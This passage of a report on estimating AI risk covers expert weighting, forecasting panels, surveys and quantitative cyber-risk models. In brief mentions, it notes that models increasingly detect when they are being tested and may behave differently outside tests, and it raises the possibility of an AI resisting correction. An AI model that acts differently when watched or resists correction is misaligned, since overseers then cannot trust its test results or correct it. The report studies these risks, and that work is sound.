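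0.05 ln(0.05/0.25) + 0.45 ln(0.45/0.125) + 0.45 ln(0.45/0.167) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.458) = 0.83

Someone who spread probability evenly over the whole range would score 0. The final information score is the average over all the questions, and for simplicity the table assumes each expert has the same score on all ten. An expert's weight is calibration multiplied by information, or zero if calibration is below a cut-off, here 0.01.

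| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth below the 5th percentile | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Between the 5th and 50th | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Between the 50th and 95th | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Above the 95th percentile | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Calibration | 0.68 | 0.002 | 0.55 |
| Information | 0.83 | 1.81 | 0.28 |
| Product | 0.57 | 0.003 | 0.15 |
| Final weight | 79% | 0% | 21% |

The truth was outside Expert B's 90% range six times out of ten, although B sounds the most precise. Even without the cut-off, B would by design have a weight of less than half a percent. In the 2018 ice-sheet study, calibration scores varied over seven orders of magnitude, while information scores varied only within a factor of three, so a narrow range could not make up for poor calibration.

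The weights can change the answer a great deal. If A puts the probability of a metre of sea-level rise from ice at 5%, B at 60% and C at 20%, the panel's probability is 28% with equal weights but 8% with performance weights.

The cut-off is there so that experts can maximise their expected long-run weight only by stating what they really believe, but the theory does not determine where it should be. Bamber and colleagues chose 0.01, which kept eight experts. A cut-off of about 0.4 would have given the best combined score but kept only two experts, so they accepted slightly lower performance to represent both workshops.

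### The evidence for performance weights

Cooke and colleagues collected 49 studies completed since 2006, with 516 experts, on subjects from volcanoes to food prices. Only 133 of the experts, about a quarter, passed a standard statistical test of calibration at the 5% level. This is a strong argument for testing experts, however the scores are used.

To test the weights on new questions, the researchers set them using about 80% of a study's test questions and checked them on the rest. For a study with ten questions, they averaged the results over all 45 ways of choosing the eight used to set the weights. Performance weights had a higher combined score than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of this happening in 42 or more studies would be about one in 5.5 million.

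In a second test, Cooke and colleagues checked whether the differences between experts were just luck. They shuffled each panel's answers at random among its members, a thousand times per study. If the experts differed only by luck, the real panel's average calibration should exceed 95% of the shuffled averages in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. Some people are therefore better than their colleagues at judging their own uncertainty, at least within one subject and one sitting. The researchers also calculate that treating the differences as real in every study would be a mistake for about ten of the 49.

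The case for the weights themselves is weaker. On the held-out questions, the average calibration score was 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights. Performance weighting still had the higher combined score, because its ranges were narrower and the combined score rewards that. Whether narrower ranges are worth the loss in calibration depends on the decision, but for a catastrophe, a range that is too wide usually does less harm than one that is too narrow. In a follow-up to the 2013 ice-sheet study, with nine experts and 3°C of warming, performance weighting kept two of the nine and lowered the 95th percentile from 112 cm under equal weights to 72 cm. If the equal-weight figure was nearer the truth, a city that built for 72 cm would be badly underprepared.

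The weights are also unstable. When Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights for the 2018 study using different subsets of 13 of its 16 test questions, eight experts received some weight at least once. For seven of them, the weight ranged from 0 to 1 depending on the subset. Cooke and colleagues accept that cross-validation supports the method in general but not any particular set of weights. In the invented example, two more misses would cut expert A's calibration score from 0.68 to 0.31 and final weight from 79% to 63%.

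Much of this evidence also comes from people who developed or use the method. *A commentary on “how to interpret expert judgment assessments”* (Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke, 2016) counts a cross-validation of 62 studies among the "independent appraisals", but Thomas Mazzuchi, who co-wrote that cross-validation, later worked with Cooke on the 49 studies. The data on the earlier studies have been public since 2008, and *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) mentions that various authors have used them for cross-validation. Together, the results justify testing experts and giving little weight to those who do very badly, but not relying entirely on whoever scores highest on ten questions.

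### Test questions for AI

Performance weighting also depends on test questions that resemble the questions of interest. Glaciologists only partly meet this condition. One test question in the 2013 study was the average mass gain or loss of Iceland's nine main glaciers and ice caps in 2009/2010. An expert who knows how uncertain that figure is probably has a better sense of the uncertainty about Greenland. But an estimate for a single year in Iceland is weak evidence of whether an expert can judge the collapse of West Antarctica.

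For AI, benchmark results are the easiest source of questions for weighting experts. Organisers could ask what share of an unpublished set of tasks the next model will solve, and they would have the answer within weeks. However, an employee of the company that built the model may already know the answer and would then earn a high weight for inside information. Organisers could avoid this by writing and running the tests themselves. Even then, the questions would test only judgement about what AI can do, not about whether and how those capabilities would lead to harm.

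Counts of incidents are more closely tied to harm. Experts might forecast, for example, how many successful ransomware attacks a country's hospitals will report next quarter. But the count depends on what hospitals choose to report, and investigators often can't tell whether the attackers used AI. An expert could forecast well by knowing the reporting system, without any special insight into AI.

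For misuse, measured uplift, the increase in people's success due to AI, is an even closer match. A panel could have given its three percentiles for the speed-up in METR's pilot before METR published the result. Trials in which novices attempt harmless laboratory work, with and without AI, would provide similar questions about biology. These trials are slow and expensive, so collecting 10 or 16 results would take a coordinated effort.

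Loss of control is the hardest case. Organisers could ask experts to predict how often a new model will break its rules in a set of test scenarios. But models increasingly detect when they are being tested, so an expert who predicts those results well may be a poor judge of how the same models behave outside tests.

Experts are also harder to test on rare events, whatever the source of the questions. Suppose an expert gives a probability of 0.1% to events that have a true probability of 1%. If organisers test the expert on ten such events, there is a 90% chance that none of them happens and the error goes unnoticed. The standard test uses 5th and 95th percentiles, so it can detect ranges that are far too narrow but cannot check a probability of one in a thousand. Cross-validation doesn't help, because the questions used to set the experts' weights and those used to check them come from the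 same list.

AI researchers have one advantage over glaciologists, who must wait decades for the answers to their main questions, because AI changes a great deal within two years. A panel could answer test questions about the next three months and target questions about the next two years. The organisers could then check whether the experts who did well on the test questions also did well on the target questions, which would measure how far skill carries over when the technology changes a great deal. A positive result would not show that the skill extends to predicting a catastrophe, but if skill did not carry over even two years, there would be little reason to weight experts by their test scores on anything more remote.

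Until someone has run that test, organisers could divide a catastrophic risk into steps and use performance weights only for steps with close test questions, such as how much time AI saves a novice at a given task. For other steps, such as whether an AI system would resist correction outside a laboratory, they could follow Morgan's practice and publish each expert's range and reasons separately.

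## Surveys, panels and forecasting tournaments on AI risk

Most published probabilities for AI risk come from surveys, standing panels and forecasting tournaments. These take less of each expert's time than Morgan's interviews, so organisers can question hundreds or thousands of people. But few include test questions, and the answers depend heavily on who takes part and how the organisers word each question.

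### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in the summer of 2025 and plans to run it for three years. It puts the same questions to AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. The panel answered the ninth wave of questions, which dealt with risk, between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The institute published the results in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

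Panellists estimated the probability that AI would directly cause a global catastrophe, meaning one that kills more than a tenth of humanity (over 800 million people at today's population) within five years. They gave estimates for different scenarios of AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

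| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute describes the difference between the scenarios as roughly fivefold. This is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the figure in the rapid scenario is more than 12 times that in the slow one. Speed may not explain all of the difference. An expert may expect rapid progress only if companies race each other and governments do not intervene, and such a race would also be dangerous for reasons other than speed.

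Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert put the probability of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%. The institute also calculated AI's share of the total risk for each panellist. The median share was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. Panellists who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming part of every path to catastrophe. Others thought the risk would be substantial even without AI.

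The panel considered a smaller disaster much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public 35%. If such an event happens, experts and superforecasters both put the chance that it comes by 2031 at 25%. For the experts, this implies a probability of about 16% by 2031 (0.62 × 0.25). Panellists most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

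The same wave covered crime and politics. The median expert expected Americans to report to the FBI $46 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2031 if AI progress was slow, and $70 billion if it was rapid. With rapid progress, experts gave a roughly 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040.

Superforecasters also expect highly capable AI slightly sooner than the experts do. In the eighth wave, conducted in April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, June 2026). The institute also repeated, for the first time, a 2025 question on AI's overall impact on society by 2040.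 Asking the same panel again shows how its views change, whereas a change between surveys that recruit new people each time may only reflect the different respondents.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the first LEAP report, attributes about half of the variation in experts' forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and half to disagreement between experts. Foreign policy experts surveyed by the Council on Foreign Relations also disagreed on almost everything about AI in 2035, though nearly all thought governments were failing to keep pace with it (*CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, July 2026).

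### A Delphi study of 24 risks

LEAP's scenarios specify how fast AI advances but not how well people protect themselves. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) does the reverse. The study used the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous estimates over several rounds and may revise them after seeing the group's answers. It began with 272 experts from 37 countries in September 2025, and 214 completed all three rounds by November.

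Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people assessed each one. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once for a "business as usual" scenario, in which organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks, and once for a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which both make cost-effective efforts.

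| Mean probability of catastrophic harm by 2030 | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from AI systems' abilities, such as deceiving people or designing weapons, whether or not anyone intends the harm. Saeri and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4% for this risk. The interval shows how much the panel's average might change with a different sample of similar experts, but not whether those experts are right.

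Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% probability of catastrophe. With mitigations, five did, and the other 19 were still above 5%. These numbers look far more alarming than LEAP's, partly because "catastrophic" means something different. Here it covers more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. LEAP uses the same financial threshold for its smaller disaster.

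The LEAP and Delphi estimates are hard to reconcile. LEAP's experts in effect gave about a 16% chance of any AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2031. The panel in Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study gave a higher chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone by 2030. Some of the gap may arise because the Delphi study includes gradual and intangible harms. It also reports means, which a few very high answers can raise, while LEAP reports medians.

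Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the 24 probabilities, because the catastrophes are probably correlated. Eighteen independent risks at 10% and six at 5% would give an 89% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030. If the other catastrophes happened only alongside the most likely one, the chance would be 21.5%. To narrow that range, organisers would have to ask how likely the catastrophes are to occur together, as Bamber and colleagues did for ice sheets.

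The scenario names may also mislead readers. As with RCP8.5, "business as usual" suggests a forecast, although the scenario excludes any safeguards introduced after September 2025. Saeri and colleagues described pragmatic mitigations in only one sentence to avoid anchoring the experts on a number, and they accept that different experts may have imagined different policies. Climate modellers avoid this problem by giving every team the same emissions.

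LEAP and the Delphi study each cover one axis of a grid like the one for hospital ransomware. Asking a panel about all four combinations of slow or rapid progress and weak or strong safeguards could show whether safeguards matter more when AI advances quickly.

### Earlier surveys and the 2022 tournament

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) was one of the early expert surveys. The median respondent gave "high-level machine intelligence" a 50% chance of arriving by around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

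The research group AI Impacts ran larger surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023 with nearly identical questions (*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. These researchers estimated a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. That date was 13 years sooner than the 2060 estimate from 738 researchers a year earlier.

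In the summer and autumn of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which covered AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Hadshar (2023) reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that it had 169 participants, roughly half of them superforecasters and half experts. They forecast first alone, then in teams from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

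After months of discussion in the tournament, AI experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely about AI risk. The median AI expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, and the median superforecaster put it at about 2%. For human extinction from AI, the medians were 3% and about 0.4%. The tournament used the same definition of catastrophe as LEAP, but its AI experts gave a higher figure than LEAP's experts gave in 2026 even for a scenario of rapid progress. AI advanced a great deal between the two, so LEAP's lower figure probably reflects who took part more than new evidence of safety.

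### Who answers, and what they are asked

Beliefs about AI differ greatly between groups. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff and 39% of American adults expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The staff know more about the technology, but people who expect less from AI are less likely to work at Anthropic.

Researchers disagree about which way expert surveys are biased. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns of too many respondents who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Saeri and colleagues worry that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk are unusually concerned about it. Both can be true, since someone who expects AI to become very powerful may also find it more frightening. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 experts through channels they could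 track, and 163 of them completed the survey. Sandkühler and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded to their survey at similar rates. Even so, worried and unworried researchers within each group may have responded at different rates.

The AI Impacts surveys contain the best-known example of a wording effect. Some researchers estimated when machines would be better and cheaper than humans at every task, and others when every occupation could be fully automated. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first. Yet the dates for a 50% chance were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Each researcher saw only one version, so nobody had to reconcile the two dates. Depending on which date is quoted, AI researchers can seem to expect human-level AI within decades or not for almost a century.

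Questions about extinction have a similar problem. In the 2023 survey, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median rose to 10% when the question specified that this would result from humans being unable to control AI, even though the narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one. Mentioning a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

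The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that used an open question to ask more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI. The centre concluded that existential risk was not their main concern. This is consistent with the 5% median, because someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening.

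Preferences about policy also don't show how likely people think a catastrophe is. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports on a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Two researchers who both put the chance of catastrophe at 3% can disagree about whether that justifies a halt.

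Even careful organisers can misreport what their experts predicted. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that LEAP's experts gave rapid progress by 2030 a 23% probability. In fact, they had predicted what share of the panel would later say that the rapid scenario fitted best. After readers objected, the institute corrected its report and the post *Introducing LEAP* (2025). The two quantities can differ a lot. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 30% chance of rapid progress, and expects 70% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario if it happens and 3% if it doesn't. The expert would then predict a share of 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 3%, or about 23%, while giving rapid progress a 30% probability.

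When an outcome is vaguely defined, people can answer different questions without knowing it. The organisers of the 2022 tournament avoided defining artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human mental abilities, by asking when Nick Bostrom would affirm that it existed. Superforecasters gave this a 20.5% chance by 2050, and a small group of experts gave it 45.5%. The question has a clear answer, but the forecasts depend partly on what people think Bostrom would count as AGI.

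Precise criteria for a forecasting question can exclude an event that most people would count. LEAP's experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

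Very small probabilities are hard to express. A Delphi participant who used whole percentage points and thought a catastrophe had a one-in-a-thousand chance had to enter either 0 or 1%, which is ten times their actual estimate. Averaging makes this worse. If 95 people out of 100 answer 0.01% and five answer 50%, the mean is 2.5%, about 250 times what almost everyone believes. The median is 0.01%, but it does not reflect the five high answers, which may be well founded.

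Each researcher in the AI Impacts surveys gave three pairs of a year and a probability, such as 10% by 2035. To get a single forecast, analysts fit a curve to each person's three points and then combine the curves. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) points out that both steps involve judgement. A combined forecast such as 2047 therefore depends partly on statistical choices that the respondents never saw.

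### How the designs compare with full elicitation

| Design | Training or preparation | Reasons recorded | Test questions | Weighting | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full elicitation protocol | Training in probability and overconfidence | Yes, in detail | Ten or more with known answers | By test score, or experts shown separately | Yes, often after discussion |
| LEAP | Detailed scenarios and definitions | Yes, in writing | None in advance, but some forecasts resolve within months | Equal, with medians by group | Some questions return in later waves |
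| Saeri and colleagues | Definitions of each risk and level of harm | Yes, but optional | None | Equal, within each expert's own fields | Twice, after seeing the group's answers |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Definitions in the questions | Not systematically | None | Equal | None, each survey has a new sample |
| 2022 tournament | Team discussion | Yes, as arguments between participants | 38 questions resolved by mid-2025 | Equal, with medians by group | Over four stages |

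The strongest part of LEAP and the Delphi study is participants' explanations of their answers. Murphy and colleagues analysed 1.7 million words of these explanations. In the ninth wave, optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress leaves society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a disaster could kill 10% of humanity. Researchers can look for evidence on that question, for example in how governments responded to earlier technological accidents.

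None of the AI surveys, panels or tournaments weights experts' answers by performance, as Cooke's method does. LEAP could add such weights most easily, because its panellists have already made many forecasts whose outcomes are now known. The institute could publish the long-range answers of its most accurate panellists next to the overall medians. At present, selecting panellists this way would probably favour those who expected fast progress.

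### A forecast whose condition came true early

*Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2025, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about large language models, the AI behind chatbots. The median expert put the yearly probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Over ten years, these rates would mean probabilities of about 3% and 14%.

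Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level only after 2030. When researchers ran the test, they found that an OpenAI model had reached it by April 2025, before the study came out. This met the condition for the experts' higher forecast, which was five times their baseline.

Even so, the experts might no longer say 1.5%. Someone who imagined AI passing the test in 2032 may also have imagined other technology of that time, including better laboratory automation and better vaccines. Bamber and colleagues partly avoided this problem by specifying both the amount of warming and when it would arrive. An early pass could also mean that the test was easier than the experts thought, and therefore a weaker sign of danger.

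The study did give governments an estimate they could act on. The median expert thought that safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders would together reduce the yearly risk to 0.4%, almost back to the baseline. A forecast of when AI would pass the test would have been wrong by years and would not have shown how to reduce the risk.

### The track record on AI progress

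The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) scores 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had resolved by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, but both groups underestimated progress in AI. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* (2026), superforecasters had given the advances that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

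The experts did better on these outcomes, but scoring only advances that happened always favours people who give high probabilities. A forecaster who gave 90% to every possible advance would look best. A fair score would also count the advances that did not happen, which is one reason to give the overall result more weight than this comparison.

Forecasts for 2025 were better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* (2026) compares a survey's median forecasts with results on several benchmarks. For FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, AI reached 72.6% against a forecast of 60%. The largest error was of the kind that matters most for risk assessment: the forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 20 points too low.

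The errors were larger for 2026. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), by a writer on AI who is a member of the LEAP panel, compares forecasts from about the previous 18 months with what happened.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd 32%, most others lower | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd 23%, the average lower | 53% by the end of 2025 |
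| Length of software task AI completes in 80% of attempts | Most forecasters about 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd estimates that things they promised within six months took six to 18 months.

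AI's progress in mathematics was the biggest surprise. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions each with a million-dollar prize. In LEAP's first report, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one or substantially help solve one by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem.

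Forecasters were right about the economy. Most expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none.

Todd's list makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the misses share a cause and are closer to one large mistake than to a dozen independent ones. Progress had sped up in 2024, and many forecasters, including Todd, put their estimates about halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, so they underestimated progress on one benchmark after another. If progress now slowed sharply, the same forecasters might overestimate it just as consistently.

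80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* (2025) reviews five groups of experts and forecasters, all of which had moved their predicted dates for AGI earlier in recent years. It treats none of the forecasts as especially reliable. A well-informed group should sometimes move its dates later, so repeated moves in one direction suggest that these groups were slow to respond to evidence.

### From near-term errors to catastrophe

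The track record bears mainly on how fast AI will advance, and much less on how dangerous it will be at each level. Suppose someone accepts the LEAP medians for 2100 and considers only the two scenarios. If they give rapid progress a 20% chance, their probability of catastrophe is 3.6% (0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%). If they raise that chance to 60%, the probability becomes 6.8%. Correcting the forecast of progress almost doubles the estimated risk without changing the 10% and 2% estimates for the two scenarios.

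Those conditional estimates could be too low or too high. Forecasters who did not foresee what AI could do in mathematics may also fail to foresee new ways for it to cause harm. But AI's abilities have so far grown faster than its effects on the economy. If harm also depends on slow changes outside the laboratory, such as companies handing over control of important systems, even very capable AI may take years to become dangerous on a large scale. The record of company leaders doesn't settle the question. They judged the pace of progress well, but they partly control that pace, and their success is weak evidence that they can judge the risks.

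Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens will not help much in judging which of two low forecasts is more accurate. Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe by 2030 a 1% chance and another gives it 0.08%. If none happens, someone who trusted them equally at the start should trust the second slightly more, by 50.2% to 49.8%. The Delphi panel's figures are much higher, so they are easier to test. If 2030 passes without a catastrophe from any of the 24 risks, that will be real evidence against them, at least where people can agree on whether a catastrophe has occurred, which they may not for risks such as damage to democracy.

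Forecasts of smaller harms offer a better test than forecasts of catastrophes or benchmarks. LEAP's median expert expected Americans to report $25 billion in cybercrime losses for 2026 if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and $31 billion if it is rapid. They reported nearly $21 billion for 2025. The FBI's next annual count will show which forecast was closer, but not how much of the loss was due to AI.

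## Formal models of AI risk

A risk model is a chain or network of causes leading from a hazard to a harm, with a number on each step. Its builders have to say how an AI catastrophe would happen, which someone who simply gives it a 1% probability does not. Critics can then dispute one step of the model instead of the whole estimate. Climate scientists set a high standard for this kind of explicit reasoning when they estimated climate sensitivity, the warming from doubled carbon dioxide.

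### Three lines of evidence for one number

In 1979 a panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney put climate sensitivity at 1.5°C to 4.5°C, without saying how likely the true value was to fall within that range. The IPCC gave the same range in 2013 and called it "likely". In 2020 Sherwood, Webb and 23 colleagues narrowed the range in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*. They used measurements and models of individual processes, such as the response of clouds to warming, together with the historical temperature record and evidence about ancient climates.

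For each possible sensitivity S, they worked out how probable each kind of evidence would be if S were the true value. If the three kinds are independent, Bayes' rule combines them:

P(S | all evidence) ∝ P(S) × P(processes | S) × P(historical warming | S) × P(ancient climates | S)

P(S) is the probability of S before considering the evidence, and ∝ means "proportional to". A sensitivity of 6°C may fit the historical record fairly well, but it fits the cold of the last ice age badly, so its final probability is low. Values below 2°C are hard to reconcile with any of the three lines of evidence.

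The result was a 66% range of 2.6°C to 3.9°C and a 5–95% range of 2.3°C to 4.7°C. Combining evidence narrows a range most when the studies are independent. Suppose three independent studies each give a 66% range of 1.9°C to 4.1°C, with bell-shaped uncertainty. Together they give 2.4°C to 3.6°C. If two of the studies share the same data and the same errors, they count as one, and the combined range is 2.2°C to 3.8°C. If all three share them, the range stays at 1.9°C to 4.1°C.

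Sherwood and colleagues took the danger of shared errors seriously because they used climate models to interpret all three kinds of evidence, so a flaw in the models could affect each of them. They repeated the calculation with different starting probabilities and allowances for shared errors, and considered the effect of dismissing one line of evidence completely. The 66% range stayed within 2.3°C to 4.5°C in their robustness tests.

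According to *A network-based constraint to evaluate climate sensitivity* (2024), the IPCC narrowed its range for climate sensitivity between its last two reports by combining several lines of evidence, even though the spread of sensitivities across climate models grew.

The Earth has warmed and cooled many times, and each episode left evidence about climate sensitivity. AI has not yet caused a global catastrophe, so AI risk modellers have no past cases from which to estimate the probability of one. Most therefore break a possible harm into steps and look for evidence about each.

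### From the number of attackers to yearly harm

The most detailed method comes from the nonprofit SaferAI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate the harm from one type of attack as a product of four factors:

expected yearly harm = actors × attempts per actor × probability of success × damage per success

Here is the calculation with invented figures for a type of ransomware attack.

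| | Without AI | With AI | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 125 | 1.25 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 30 | 1.5 |
| Probability of success | 5% | 7% | 1.4 |
| Damage per successful attack | $400,000 | $440,000 | 1.1 |
| Expected yearly harm | $40 million | $115.5 million | 2.9 |

The expected harm almost triples, even though no factor rises by more than half. An analyst who measured only AI's effect on the success of an attack would find a 40% increase and miss most of the change.

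The method has six steps. Modellers first choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack. For cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues' suggested lists give 560 combinations, which they narrow down by considering past attacks, plausibility and how AI could help. Modellers then divide each scenario into the four factors and split the probability of success into stages.

The third step is to use incident reports and other records to estimate the risk without AI, and to have an expert review the figures. To test whether this review catches mistakes, the team sent one reviewer 12 probabilities, having falsified three of them and the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three. This is reassuring, but there was only one reviewer, and the planted errors may have been easier to spot than honest ones.

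Fourth, the modellers choose measurable indicators of what AI can do. They mostly use benchmarks, which are cheap and allow comparisons between AI models. Fifth, they rely on expert judgement to link the benchmarks to the real world. They rank the tasks in a benchmark by difficulty and pick about five. For each task, they ask experts to suppose that it is the hardest an AI model can reliably solve, and to estimate how likely a criminal group with full access to the model is to succeed at a given stage of the attack.

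The experts follow the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Each expert first works alone and gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two extremes. The experts then discuss their answers as a group and each make a second private estimate, and the organisers combine these second estimates. A scenario with ten factors and five levels of AI capability requires 50 sets of answers from each expert, which can take up to a month of part-time work.

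In the sixth step, a computer turns these answers into a distribution for the total harm. It fits a Beta distribution to each expert's answers about probabilities, which stays between 0 and 1 and can be skewed in either direction. For quantities such as the number of attackers, it fits a related curve, the PERT distribution, whose mean is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6. If the lowest value is 50 attackers, the most likely is 100 and the highest is 400, the mean is 142, which is above the most likely value because the upper tail is longer.

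A Monte Carlo simulation then draws a random value for every factor, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. Each round uses only one expert's curves. This matters because experts who are pessimistic about one factor are often pessimistic about others. Suppose one expert expects 10% of attempts to succeed and cause $1 million in damage each, and another expects 2% and $200,000. Their expected losses per attempt are $100,000 and $4,000, which average $52,000. Averaging each factor across the experts before multiplying would give only $36,000.

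The final distribution describes uncertainty about the average yearly harm. It does not show how bad a single year could be, and Murray and colleagues recommend modelling extreme events separately. If 999 attacks cost $100,000 each and one costs $1 billion, the average cost per attack is about $1.1 million. An expert thinking of typical attacks would estimate a tenth of that or less.

### What the cyber study found

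*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. It found that the best AI available in October 2025 increased the expected harm in seven of the nine, with the largest increase for amateur phishing. An AI model able to solve every task in the two benchmarks the paper used would increase the harm considerably more.

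None of the four factors was the main cause in every scenario, so AI appears to affect both the quantity and the quality of attacks. The increase was not consistently larger for either skilled or unskilled attackers. Many frontier companies' safety frameworks focus on whether AI lets less skilled people do something new, so they could miss risks from attackers who are already competent.

In the other two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage by leading states, small decreases in several factors combined to lower the expected harm. One explanation is that AI tools of the time would have misled or slowed skilled attackers. But part of the fall came from how the team produced the estimates. The baseline ranges were wide and lopsided, and the ranges for attacks with AI were often narrower and more symmetrical, which lowers the mean even if nobody expects AI to hinder an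 attack.

Two simplifications affect all nine results. In the models, attackers have unrestricted access to AI, without the safeguards that developers build into their systems. The models also leave out new defences, including those that use AI. Safeguards and new defences would both reduce the harm. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions and present them as a starting point for debate. Much stronger AI models have come out since October 2025, so the study's higher capability level is now probably the more relevant one.

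### Simulated experts

Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against small businesses. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For the other scenarios, the team gave an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, detailed descriptions of five imaginary experts and asked it to answer as each one.

In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The formula multiplies three quantities, so if the estimates for all three were 70% too low, the total would be 97% too low. In the study, the human and simulated experts' estimates of the increase in total harm could differ by more than a factor of ten.

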